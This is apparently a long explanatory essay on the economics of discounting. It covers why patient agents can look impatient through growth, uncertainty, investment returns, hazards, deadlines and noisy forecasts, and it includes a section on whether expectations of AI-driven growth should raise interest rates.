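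Strotz's result concerns the weight on utility, and he warned readers not to confuse this with the rate at which a person trades resources at one date for resources at another. The patient agent with linearly growing resources has a hyperbolic D(t) but constant weights on utility, so it meets his condition. Its hyperbola is fixed to calendar dates. A unit in year 100 has a low value because of what the agent will have in that year, and the agent always values a unit in year 101 at 600/605 of a unit in year 100, however near those years are to the present. A hyperbolic discounter's curve moves with the present and is always steepest there.

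According to Strotz, a person who doesn't notice that they overturn their own plans becomes a spendthrift. One who notices may lock money away, arrange a penalty for giving in, or choose the best plan among those they expect to follow. A patient agent with correct expectations gains nothing from these precautions, so its refusal to pay for them would help distinguish it from a hyperbolic discounter.

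The distinction also affects public policy. Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, compares the constant 2 per cent rate that the American government has recommended for public projects with the declining British schedule. The British rate is 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent for delays of 31 to 75 years, and 2.5 per cent after that. He shows that a fixed declining schedule like this violates a version of time consistency even if the officials' tastes change. For example, a project might cost 1 unit in 2106 and return 1.03 units in 2107. An official judging it in 2026 would apply the 2.5 per cent rate and approve it, but an official using the same schedule in 2106 would apply 3.5 per cent and cancel it.

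A government that expected growth to slow could justify declining rates without this problem, but only if it tied them to calendar years. Once growth slowed, the rate for short delays would fall too. The agent with linear growth, for example, discounts the coming year at about 5 per cent in year 0 and at about 2.5 per cent in year 20, instead of starting its original schedule again.

### Uncertain growth

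If an agent maximises expected utility but doesn't know how much it will have in year t, D(t) is the expected value of (c_t/c₀)^(−η), for a unit that arrives whatever happens to the agent's other resources.

Suppose log growth, the yearly change in the logarithm of resources, is equally likely to be 25 or −15 per cent, so its mean is 5 per cent and its standard deviation is 20 per cent. With η = 2, a good year multiplies the value of an extra unit by 0.61, and a bad year multiplies it by 1.35. The average is 0.98, compared with 0.90 if log growth were certain to be 5 per cent. A bad year raises the value of an extra unit by more than a good year lowers it, so uncertainty makes the agent value later units more.

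If log growth has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each year's shock is independent of the others, each year multiplies the expected marginal utility by e^(−ημ + ½η²σ²). The discount rate is therefore

ημ − ½η²σ²

With μ = 5 per cent, σ = 20 per cent and η = 2, the discount rate would be 10 per cent if growth were certain, but uncertainty lowers it by 8 percentage points to 2 per cent. Expected resources grow by about 7 per cent a year, so an observer who looked only at average growth would predict a discount rate of 14 per cent.

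Uncertainty can also reverse the effect of η. With these values of μ and σ, the rate is 3 per cent for η = 1, peaks at about 3.1 per cent for η = 1.25, and falls to zero for η = 2.5. With η = 3 it is −3 per cent. Although the agent expects to be richer next year, it values a guaranteed unit then more than a unit now, because the unit would help so much in a bad year. These results depend on large shocks. If σ were 2 per cent instead of 20, uncertainty would lower the rate for η = 2 by less than 0.1 percentage points.

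Independent shocks lower the discount rate but leave the curve exponential, since every year multiplies the value of a unit by the same factor. Persistent uncertainty bends it. Suppose the agent has η = 1 and knows that its resources will grow at a steady rate for ever, but thinks that the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. Then

D(t) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.05t)

The discount rate starts at 3 per cent, the average of the two growth rates, but falls to about 1.07 per cent by year 100 and keeps falling towards 1 per cent. An extra unit in year 100 is worth 0.37 of a unit now if growth has been slow, and 0.007 if it has been fast. The slow case accounts for about 98 per cent of the expected value, so the agent discounts the distant future almost as if slow growth were certain.

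When shocks are independent from year to year, good years partly offset bad ones, and the variance of log resources grows in proportion to time. When the agent is unsure of the growth rate itself, the same error recurs every year, so the variance it adds grows with the square of time. In that case, uncertainty lowers the average discount rate more as the horizon lengthens. Shocks that persist for some years and then fade have an intermediate effect.

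Martin Weitzman made this kind of averaging famous as an argument for declining discount rates, and Christian Gollier developed the version based on persistent uncertainty about growth. Chambers and colleagues describe how Weitzman also applied the idea to disagreement among experts. If experts recommend different constant rates and we average their discount functions, the lowest rates again dominate at long horizons. Averaging over an unknown hazard rate has a similar effect.

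An agent with uncertain growth may change its ranking of dated payments as it learns, whereas a hyperbolic discounter changes its ranking without learning anything. In year 0, an agent unsure whether its growth will be 1 or 5 per cent prefers 1.03 units in year 101 to 1 unit in year 100. If it discovers in year 50 that the rate is 5 per cent, it will prefer the earlier unit. This is consistent with its original plan, because in year 0 it would already have chosen the earlier unit if growth were fast.

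### Agents that maximise the growth of their wealth

Adamou, Berman and colleagues (2020), in *Microfoundations of Discounting*, derive several of these discount curves without a utility function or a weight on time. Their agents choose whichever of two certain payments at known dates would make their wealth grow faster. The choice depends on how their wealth grows and on the period over which they measure growth.

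They consider wealth that changes by a fixed flow, as when someone saves the same amount each month, and wealth that compounds at a rate r because the owner reinvests it. The measuring period may be the same for both payments, as for a day labourer who can do only one job a day and chooses the next one every evening, however long today's job takes. Or it may end when the chosen payment arrives, as for a freelancer who can start a new project as soon as the current one is finished. If h is the time until the earlier payment and d is the further delay until the later one, these assumptions give the following discount functions:

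| | Wealth changes by a fixed flow | Wealth compounds at rate r |
|---|---|---|
| Same measuring period for both payments | no discounting | e^(−rd) |
| Period ends when the chosen payment arrives | 1/(1 + d/h) | e^(−rd)/(1 + d/h), for small payments |

When both options are compared over the same period, an agent with a fixed flow takes the larger payment. If returns compound, it compares the later payment with what the earlier one would have grown to by then, so all the discounting comes from the return on investment. Discounting becomes hyperbolic when an early payment frees the agent for other work. The freelancer then compares income per month, dividing each payment by the number of months until it arrives, h for the earlier payment and h + d for the later one.

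For large payments under compounding, the agent's existing wealth also matters. Adamou and colleagues consider a choice between $1,000 after one year and $2,500 after two, with r at 3 per cent. If the agent has $500, its wealth grows faster with the earlier payment, at about 1.1 a year compared with 0.9 for the later one. An agent with $5,500 does better to wait, and the better choice changes at a wealth of about $2,277. This fits evidence that richer people discount less steeply, without requiring them to have more self-control.

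The steepness of the hyperbola in this model is 1/h, which increases as the earlier payment approaches, whereas k for the patient agent with linear growth depends on how fast its resources rise. Suppose a freelancer can have 1,000 at one date or 1,500 two months later. Six months before the earlier date, the earlier payment brings 167 a month and the later one 188, so she prefers to wait. Two months before it, they bring 500 and 375, so she prefers the earlier payment. Her preference switches four months before it, when both bring 250.

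The dated payments are the same and she has learned nothing new, so she violates time consistency as Halevy defines it. Like the hyperbolic discounter, she also violates stationarity but satisfies time invariance. Adamou and colleagues argue that their agents are consistent because they always prefer faster growth and only their circumstances change. This defence seems too easy, since a hyperbolic discounter could equally say that it always maximises utility discounted from the present moment, and that only the present moment has changed.

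The switch is also unlikely to serve the freelancer's own aim. Suppose that whenever she is paid, she faces the same choice again, starting six months before the earlier date. She earns 1,500 every eight months, or 188 a month, if she keeps to her plan, but only 1,000 every six months, or 167 a month, if she always switches. After four months, waiting for the larger payment takes two extra months and brings 500 more. That is 250 a month, which is better than anything else she can do with the time. Switching makes sense only if taking the earlier payment opens up work that pays more than 250 a month.

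Adamou and colleagues acknowledge that their growth rates assume, in effect, that the agent could keep repeating the choice at the same pace. As the earlier payment gets close, h approaches zero and the payment's growth rate rises without limit, as though the freelancer could collect 1,000 every day or every minute. The model is therefore least realistic for nearly immediate payments, where its agents look most impatient.

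## Does the agent still look impatient once it can save and invest?

So far the agent has mostly had to use each unit of resources when it arrived. Few agents are so constrained, since people have savings accounts and mortgages, and a firm can invest this year's profit. Suppose that the agent can lend and borrow any amount at a return r of 5 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and that everyone repays their debts.

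### Choosing between receipts

If someone offers this agent 100 units today or 104 next year, it should take the 100 even if it doesn't want to use anything before next year, because it can lend them out and have about 105 by then. If the later payment is 106, it should wait even if it is desperate to spend now, because it can borrow almost 101 today and repay the loan with the 106. In general, it values a unit that arrives at date t at

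D(t) = e^(−rt)

whatever its δ and η. Whichever offer is worth more today at the market rate lets it carry out any spending plan that the other would pay for, with something left over. Economists call this Fisher separation, after the American economist Irving Fisher, because the choice of receipts is separate from the choice of when to spend them. In an experiment with dated payments, a patient agent and one with a δ of 20 per cent would give identical answers, provided that both had good access to a bank.

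An agent with strong pure time preference can even seem to have none. Heal's *Discounting* gives the example of an exhaustible resource, a fixed stock that earns no return. Someone who lives off a store of grain that neither grows nor rots has such a stock. With logarithmic utility and a δ of 5 per cent, they eat 5 per cent less each year. But they don't mind whether an extra sack arrives now or in ten years, as long as the store lasts until then, because they can eat a sack from the store today and replace it when the extra one arrives. Their discount rate for grain is therefore zero, the same as the return on grain.

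Fisher separation fails when borrowing is expensive or impossible. A patient student with η = 2, whose income grows by 5 per cent a year, discounts later money at 10 per cent if she spends her income as it comes. She would therefore like to borrow at the market rate of 5 per cent. If no bank will lend to her, she keeps discounting at 10 per cent and looks more impatient than the market. If she can borrow only at 8 per cent, she borrows until her discount rate falls to 8 per cent.

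Governments also face a gap between the return on investments and the discount rate given by the Ramsey rule, δ + ηg. Suppose that the rule gives a rate of 2 per cent, a sea wall would return 3 per cent, and other projects that nobody has funded would return 5 per cent. Greaves points out that each rate is used for a different comparison. The sea wall is better than consuming the money now, because it returns more than 2 per cent, but worse than investing in the other projects, because they return 5 per cent. The political scientist Bjørn Lomborg used the second comparison to argue against cutting emissions, because development projects in poor countries have higher returns. Higher returns elsewhere are a good reason to reject the sea wall only if the money would go to those other projects instead.

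### Choosing how fast spending grows

Pure time preference and the shape of utility do affect how the agent spends. If it moves a small unit of spending from now to date t, it loses u′(c₀) in utility now. The unit grows to e^(rt) units, each of which adds e^(−δt)·u′(c_t). If the gain were larger than the loss, the agent should postpone more spending, and if it were smaller, it should postpone less. Under the best plan the two are equal:

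u′(c₀) = e^((r−δ)t) · u′(c_t)

When η is constant and spending grows at a steady rate g, marginal utility falls at the rate ηg, so this equation becomes r = δ + ηg, or

g = (r − δ) / η

Economists call this the Keynes-Ramsey condition. Johns Hopkins University's *The Ramsey/Cass-Koopmans (RCK) Model* derives the same condition for a whole economy, in which r can change as people build up capital.

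For a patient agent the condition is ηg = r. With logarithmic utility, η = 1. If the agent's spending is level and it can lend at 5 per cent a year, an extra unit is as useful to it next year as now, but lending one unit now gives it 1.05 next year. It therefore gains by spending less now and more later. Each cut makes its future self richer, so an extra unit later becomes less useful. The agent keeps postponing spending until its spending grows by 5 per cent a year, the rate at which growth discounting exactly offsets the return.

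The agent therefore discounts later resources at 5 per cent, not 10. The return on investment and the agent's rising spending are both sound reasons to prefer a unit of resources sooner. But once the agent has adjusted its spending, they are two measures of the same rate, so adding them would count it twice.

### An agent with 10,000 units

Suppose a patient agent with logarithmic utility has 10,000 units of wealth, no other income, and 100 years to live on it. Its invested wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and its spending grows at the same rate, so it sets aside the same amount today for each year's spending. That amount is 10,000 divided by 100, so it spends about 100 units in the first year. Its wealth earns about 500 units that year, so it saves about 80 per cent of its income.

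By year 20 the agent is spending 272 units a year. Its wealth peaks at about 109,000 in year 80. It then runs this down, and by the end it is spending more than 14,000 a year.

If offered 100 units today or 104 next year, the agent takes the 100. It would do the same even if it had to spend the payment as soon as it arrived, because its spending will have risen by 5 per cent by next year. When it is free to invest, it spends only about 1 of the 100 units in the first year and saves the rest. An observer who saw only the choice of payment might call the agent impatient, but one who also saw how much it saved would think it miserly.

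The table compares it with other agents that have the same wealth, return and horizon.

| Agent | Spending in the first year | Yearly growth of spending | Share of first-year income saved | 100 now or 104 next year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0, η = 1 | 100 | 5% | 80% | 100 now |
| δ = 0, η = 2 | 272 | 2.5% | 46% | 100 now |
| δ = 5%, η = 1 | 503 | none | none | 100 now |
| δ = 8%, η = 1 | 800 | −3% | none, and uses up 300 of its wealth | 100 now |

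Saving is better evidence of δ than choices between payments, but it is not conclusive. An agent with δ = 2.5 per cent and η = 1 would spend the same amount every year as the patient agent in the second row. An observer could tell them apart only by seeing them at a different rate of return. At 7 per cent, the patient agent's spending would grow by 3.5 per cent a year and the other's by 4.5 per cent.

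### An agent with no last year

A nation or a foundation may have no final date to plan for. If its spending starts at c₀ and grows at the rate g for ever, the plan costs c₀/(r − g) today, provided that g is below r. A patient agent chooses g = r/η. Setting the cost equal to its wealth W gives

c₀ = (1 − 1/η) · rW

The agent earns a return of rW on its wealth, spends a share 1 − 1/η of that return, and saves the remaining 1/η. With η = 2 and a return of 500 on 10,000 units of wealth, it spends 250 and saves 250. It saves two thirds of the return if η = 1.5 and a quarter if η = 4. The share saved doesn't depend on r. A higher r makes saving more rewarding but also makes the agent richer later, and with these utility functions the two effects leave the share unchanged.

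The formula works only if η is above 1. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the agent wants to set aside an equal share of today's wealth for every year, but it cannot divide 10,000 units into infinitely many equal shares above zero. Every feasible plan therefore gives some later year a smaller share than an earlier one. Moving some resources from the earlier year to the later one would raise total utility, so no plan is best. An agent with η below 1 has even more reason to wait, since it wants the shares to grow. With linear utility, it gains about 5 per cent each year it postpones using a unit, but postponing forever is the worst plan because the agent would never use anything.

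Ramsey's idea of Bliss, a maximum level of enjoyment, solves the problem for some utility functions. With u(c) = −1/c, for which η = 2, utility rises towards zero without reaching it, so zero can serve as Bliss. The agent that spends 250 units in the first year falls short of Bliss by 1/250, and the shortfall shrinks by 2.5 per cent a year. The shortfalls over all years add up to about 0.16, a finite total that the agent can minimize.

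If B is the utility at Bliss, Ramsey's rule for saving is

saving × u′(c) = B − u(c)

HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* derives the rule and explains the reasoning behind it, which Ramsey credited to John Maynard Keynes. If a nation saved enough extra this year to put itself a year ahead of schedule forever, it would lose utility roughly equal to the amount it normally saves times the marginal utility of spending. In return, it would skip a year at its present level and add a year close to Bliss, a gain of B − u(c). Under the best plan, the loss equals the gain. For the agent spending 250 units, u′(c) is 1/250² and the gain is 1/250, so it should save 250, as the 1/η formula also implies. Some writers call this saving rule the Keynes-Ramsey rule, a name that others use for the condition on growth.

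Logarithmic and linear utility rise without limit, so they have no Bliss to measure from. Plans can instead be compared by the overtaking criterion, which Heal credits to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and others. One plan is better than another if, from some date onwards, its total utility so far is always higher. Suppose two agents with logarithmic utility each start with 10,000 units. One always saves 80 per cent of its return, so its spending starts at 100 units and grows by 4 per cent a year. The other always saves 90 per cent, so its spending starts at 50 units and grows by 4.5 per cent a year. The second agent's spending catches up after about 139 years and its total utility after about 277, so its plan is better by this criterion.

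But the criterion also ranks saving 95 per cent above saving 90, and 99 above 95. It can rank these plans without discounting, but none is best because there is always a better one. It also leaves some pairs unranked. If one plan gives utilities of 2, 0, 0 and 2 over and over, and another gives 1 every year, the running totals keep passing each other, so neither plan stays ahead.

Greaves collects several other replies to the problem of infinite futures. Gollier questions why there has to be a best plan, when we can often tell whether a change would be an improvement. This is reasonable for a government judging a single project, but it doesn't help an agent with logarithmic utility decide when to stop postponing. Partha Dasgupta replies that even if the mathematics required a positive δ, an arbitrarily small one would do. The agent would then have a best plan, but it wouldn't be a sensible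 one. With logarithmic utility, an agent with no last year spends a fraction δ of its wealth each year, so at a δ of 0.1 per cent it would spend 10 of its 10,000 units and save 98 per cent of its income.

Others reply that humanity will not last for ever, so the infinite case need not worry us. Heal observes that a plan for a very long but finite future usually looks much like the plan for an infinite one. With η = 2, the agent spends 272 units in the first year if it has 100 years, 252 if it has 200, and 250 if its future is infinite. With logarithmic utility, no best plan exists for an infinite future. The agent spends 50 units in the first year if it has 200 years and 1 unit if it has 10,000, so a finite horizon guarantees that a best plan exists but doesn't make it less extreme.

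### Is so much saving absurd?

Arrow took the amount of saving as a reason to reject a zero δ. His figure of more than two thirds of income corresponds to an η just under 1.5 in the model above. Groom and Maddison's best guess for η in the United Kingdom was 1.5, so the result does not depend on an unusual utility function. In a related argument about behaviour, the economists Mancur Olson and Martin Bailey argued in 1981 that people with no pure time preference who could earn a positive return would cut their present spending drastically to provide for the future. Since people don't, Olson and Bailey concluded that they must have a positive δ, unless marginal utility falls very steeply as people get richer.

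A positive δ reduces saving. With no last year, the agent saves a share (r − δ)/(ηr) of its return. If r is 5 per cent and η is 1.5, raising δ from zero to 3.5 per cent lowers the share from two thirds to 20 per cent. Keeping δ at zero and raising η to 5 has the same effect. However, an η of 5 also implies that an extra pound does 32 times as much good for someone alive today with half your income, which would justify carrying money to them in Okun's leaky bucket even if 96 per cent were lost on the way. Someone who finds that absurd needs a different reply, or a model with separate parameters for inequality between periods and inequality between people.

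I find the assumptions about returns a better place to look.

The agent in these examples lives entirely off investments with a constant return. If that return were lower, the agent would save the same share of a smaller income. But as a nation builds more machines, each new one eventually adds less than the last, so the return falls. In the Johns Hopkins model, better technology also raises wages. The return, after allowing for depreciation and population growth, then settles at δ + ηφ, where φ is the growth rate of productivity.

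This changes the result considerably. Suppose a patient nation has η = 1.5, a third of its income comes from capital, and depreciation and population growth are negligible. In the long run it saves only about 22 per cent of its income, because the saving share is a third divided by η. It may have to save more while it builds up its capital, but it no longer has to save Arrow's two thirds permanently. Greaves likewise reports that assuming more technical progress lowers the best rate of saving. The objection is strongest against an agent that can keep finding good investments however much it has already invested.

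Rising wages also reduce an individual's need to save. A patient worker with η = 2, no savings, and wages that grow by 2.5 per cent a year has no reason to save when the return is 5 per cent, because spending her wages as she earns them already satisfies ηg = r. If she came to expect wage growth of 10 per cent, she would want to borrow.

### Should expectations of AI-driven growth raise interest rates?

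One worker can borrow without affecting the interest rate, but a whole population cannot borrow from itself. If most people expected to be much richer, they would try to save less or borrow more, and the interest rate would rise until they were content to wait. An individual's g therefore adjusts to a given r, while in an economy whose growth is given, r adjusts until it equals δ + ηg.

In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning to ask whether financial markets expected artificial intelligence to transform the economy soon. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the claim that market prices reflect the available information. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) were low on loans of 30 to 50 years, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

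Their longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, gives a rough calculation with logarithmic utility and a δ of 1 per cent. Growth of 1 per cent a year implies a real interest rate of 2 per cent, while growth of 30 per cent, their benchmark for transformative AI, implies 31 per cent. If people expected AI to cause human extinction, the rate would also rise, because they would see less point in saving.

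To test the link between growth and interest rates, Chow and his co-authors used bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the observations overlap. They also used professional forecasts from 89 countries and found that real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the latest version of Chow and colleagues' paper, dated June 2026, still finds this positive relationship across countries. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a modest or even negative relationship.

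Real interest rates have risen since the argument first appeared, but AI does not seem to be the cause. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* that many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around major AI releases, four such estimates each fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

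Andrews and Farboodi found a similar pattern in bond yields around 30 releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. To explain the fall in a simple model with η = 2, the average release would have had to lower expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or make an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations.

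The safe interest rate may stay low despite fast growth if the gains from AI go to people other than those who buy safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe rate falls to nearly zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism, AI shifts wealth towards owners of risky assets, and the people whose saving sets the price of bonds may become poorer even as the economy grows. If so, their consumption growth, g, is negative, and the Ramsey rule gives a low rate. Risk can also hold the rate down. In a model by Wachter and Wachter, expected long-term growth is about 7 per cent but very uncertain, and the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

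New goods raise a more basic difficulty, because they could keep marginal utility high even for people who become much richer. Chow and colleagues accept this point, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose that someone's utility is the sum of concave utilities from separate goods, and that their spending rises tenfold. If they buy ten times as much of the same goods, an extra pound adds far less utility than before. But if there are also ten times as many goods worth buying, they can spend the same amount on each as before, and an extra pound adds just as much utility. Growth discounting then disappears, and the prospect of rapid growth gives them no reason to borrow, though the prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates.

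New goods would cancel the effect completely only if they appeared fast enough to absorb all the extra spending. Real interest rates tend to be higher when growth is higher, which suggests that new goods have not appeared that fast at ordinary rates of growth, but this is weak evidence about growth of 30 per cent a year. For instance, if future medical advances let people buy extra decades of healthy life, even someone who expected to be very rich by then would have good reason to save for them.

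## What else makes a patient agent choose the earlier reward?

If a patient agent's resources stay level and it cannot invest, it values an extra unit equally whenever the unit arrives. It values a later unit less if that unit might never arrive, or might arrive after the agent's last chance to use it. An agent that faces neither risk can still look impatient because it cannot see far ahead.

### Rewards that may vanish

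A blackbird waits beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen, but a flock of crows may eat them all first. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, use this example to explain the conventional reason for discounting. Suppose the crows are equally likely to come on any day, so that the hazard rate h is constant. The berries survive a short interval Δt with probability 1 − hΔt, and over many such intervals the probabilities multiply to e^(−ht). The discount function is therefore

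D(t) = e^(−ht)

At a hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, a unit due in year 20 is worth 0.37 of a unit now. Growth of 5 per cent a year gives the same figure when utility is logarithmic. An agent that faces both multiplies the two factors, so its discount rate is h + ηg. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same reasoning to lenders, who should charge enough interest to cover the borrower's chance of default.

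A hazard that the payer will fail makes the agent discount only that payer's promises, while a hazard that the agent itself will die makes it discount everything that comes later, including its own savings. The hazard of death also gives a best plan to an agent with logarithmic utility and no fixed last year, which otherwise had none. If that hazard is 5 per cent and the agent has no use for wealth after its death, it spends 5 per cent of its wealth each year, exactly as an immortal agent with a δ of 5 per cent would.

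Only the patient agent would give up utility to reduce its risk of death. Suppose each agent gets 1 unit of utility a year for as long as it lives. At an annual hazard of death h, the patient agent expects 1/h units in total, which is 20 at 5 per cent and 25 at 4 per cent. It would therefore give up as much as a fifth of its yearly utility to lower the hazard from 5 to 4 per cent. The immortal agent also values its future at 20 units, but it has no risk of death to reduce.

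### When the hazard is unknown

People rarely know how reliable a promise is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this ignorance can turn an exponential curve into a hyperbola. Suppose the hazard λ is constant but unknown, and the agent's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Low hazards then seem likelier than high ones. Averaging the survival curves over these beliefs gives

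D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)·e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

When k is 5 per cent a year, this curve is the same as the one for the agent with logarithmic utility whose resources start at 100 and rise by 5 units a year.

The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time probably faces a low hazard. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) gives the example of a deal that is still alive after 80 months and so will probably be alive after 100. The expected hazard for a reward that has survived t years is k/(1 + kt). With k at 5 per cent, it falls to 2.5 per cent by year 20. This result depends on the agent thinking the hazard might be almost zero. If it knew the hazard was at least 1 per cent, its discount rate could never fall below 1 per cent.

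Uncertain returns can have a similar effect. Said describes a result by Farmer and Geanakoplos showing that if the interest rate follows a random walk in percentage steps, the correct discount curve approaches a hyperbola at very long delays.

An agent that doesn't know the hazard does not overturn its plans, though its choice can depend on how far away the payments are. Suppose a stranger offers 10 units now or 15 next year, and the agent's average estimate of the hazard is high, at k = 1 per year. The later payment has a 1/2 chance of arriving, so it is worth 7.5 units and the agent takes the 10. If the choice is between 10 units in year 2 and 15 in year 3, the chances are 1/3 and 1/4, so the payments are worth 3.33 and 3.75 units and the agent prefers to wait.

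If both offers still stand in year 2, the agent raises its estimate of the stranger's reliability. The chance that the offer lasts one more year is now 3/4, so the 15 units are worth 11.25 and the agent still waits. Its choices violate stationarity but are time consistent, like those of the patient agent with rising resources. If a different stranger appeared in year 2 and offered 10 units at once or 15 a year later, the agent would return to its original estimate and take the 10. An observer who mistook the two strangers for one would wrongly conclude that the agent had changed its mind.

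Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that an unknown hazard cannot explain why people put off unpleasant tasks. In February, most people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April. As April approaches, many put the work off until the 15th. In Sozou's model, they should instead become more determined to do it early, because a task that has not gone away by late March probably won't in the next two weeks.

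Their own explanation relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose the blackbird can watch only one of two bushes. The raspberries hold 100 calories and should be ripe on day 10, while the blackberries hold 125 and should be ripe on day 20. Judged from day 0, each bush has a 4 per cent chance of ripening on any given day before its due date. Crows come at a hazard rate of 5 per cent a day. On day 0, the raspberries are worth about 68 calories in expectation and the blackberries 72, so the bird watches the blackberries.

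If neither bush has ripened by day 9, the raspberries are worth 95 calories and the blackberries 89. Much of the blackberries' appeal came from the chance that they would ripen early, and that chance shrinks as the days pass. The bird should switch to the raspberries soon after day 5. Dasgupta and Maskin regard this reversal as consistent because the bird gains by it. They suggest that animals and people have evolved urges that switch in this way, and that these urges lead to bad choices when the timing of rewards differs from what their ancestors faced.

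### Deadlines

A reward that arrives safely can also be useless if the agent has no further opportunity to spend it. Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, gives the example of a funding agency whose budget expires on a fixed date. Proposals arrive at random, averaging λ a month, and the agency must decide how much to spend on each one as it arrives. It maximises the expected sum of utilities and gives no weight to when they occur.

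With T − t months left, the chance of at least one more proposal is 1 − e^(−λ(T−t)). The agency should spend on the current proposal until one more pound there adds as much utility as a pound saved would add in expectation. It therefore saves a pound only if, supposing that another proposal does come, the pound would add at least

1 / (1 − e^(−λ(T−t)))

times as much utility then as now. If proposals come once a month on average, this ratio is almost exactly 1 with a year to go, 1.6 with a month to go, and 4.5 with a week to go. The agency spreads its spending evenly at first and becomes more and more eager to spend as the deadline approaches.

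Kosowsky solves the model exactly for an agent with a single resource that it cannot divide, such as one grant. Suppose the quality of proposals is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agency's utility equals the quality of the proposal it funds. If the unspent grant is worth V, a new proposal improves on waiting by ½(1 − V)² on average, so V falls at the rate ½λ(1 − V)² and reaches zero at the deadline. The solution is

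V = 1 − 2 / (λ(T − t) + 2)

The agency funds any proposal whose quality is above V. The next table shows how its standards fall when λ is one per month, and how much it would lose if its money arrived a month late.

| Months left | Lowest quality it accepts | Loss from getting the money a month late |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.86 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 0.75 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 100% |

This agent always prefers to receive a given payment sooner, because it can keep the money until a good proposal appears. An agent with concave utility that had to spend each payment immediately might prefer to receive part of it later, because two modest portions can add more utility than one large one.

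When the later payment is larger, the choice depends on how close both dates are to the deadline. In January, an agency with a December deadline may prefer to wait from February to March for more money, but not from November to December. Hyperbolic discounting predicts the opposite pattern, in which the agency would be most impatient about the nearest dates. The agency is also time-consistent, because when November comes it still takes the earlier payment, as it planned in January.

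The model can also produce too much delay. Suppose the agency thinks it has broad interests but cares about only a few subjects. Most proposals will disappoint it, and it will blame bad luck and keep waiting for better ones. Kosowsky offers this as an explanation of procrastination. The agency isn't struggling with self-control, and it would see no point in committing itself to spend earlier.

### Running out of resources

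In the cases above, the agent could not affect the danger it faced. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop for good when their budget reaches zero, so each choice changes the chance of continuing. The agents try to maximise the plain sum of their rewards. Gains add to their budget and losses reduce it, but they can never lose more than they have left.

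Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. When it runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give a very detailed one.

| Reply | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
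| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

When the assistant has plenty of goodwill, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average reward. With 10 units of goodwill and one round left, it prefers the very detailed answer, because it can lose at most 10, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. If it has little goodwill but many rounds remain, it asks for more detail, because staying in the conversation is worth more than any single reward. In the example, the assistant stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

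Jarne Ornia and colleagues study attitudes to risk and don't offer their agents a choice between earlier and later rewards, but their stopping rule would affect such a choice. A shopkeeper with no savings who must pay 10 units of rent tonight or close for ever should take 10 units today over 30 tomorrow, however patient she is. If she already had 10 units in the till, she could wait. A small budget can also favour later rewards. The assistant that asks for more detail gives up about 8 units now to protect what it can earn later, and an observer might think it unusually patient.

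### Forecasts that blur with distance

In the model in *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017), a perfectly patient agent appears to discount the future because it forecasts distant events badly. The paper introduces the model with a driver who sees a distant pothole, takes it for a small one and drives on, then hits it seconds later and finds that it is large. Her misjgudgment of its size explains why she drove on, without any need to assume that she cared less about her car a few seconds in the future.

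The agent wants to know the utility u of some event t periods away. It imagines the event and gets an estimate s, which is right on average but noisy, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to t. It also knows what events of this kind are usually like. Their average utility is μ, and their variance is σ_u². Bayes' rule tells it to combine the two sources, and its best forecast is

μ + D(t)·(s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

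Here α is the variance of the noise at a distance of one period, divided by σ_u². The agent trusts its estimate completely for an event in the present, but relies almost entirely on the usual value μ, the mean of its prior, for one in the far future. If μ is zero, the average forecast is D(t)·u, so the agent acts as though it discounted utility hyperbolically. A researcher who assumed that the agent knew the true utilities would mistake D(t) for its time preference.

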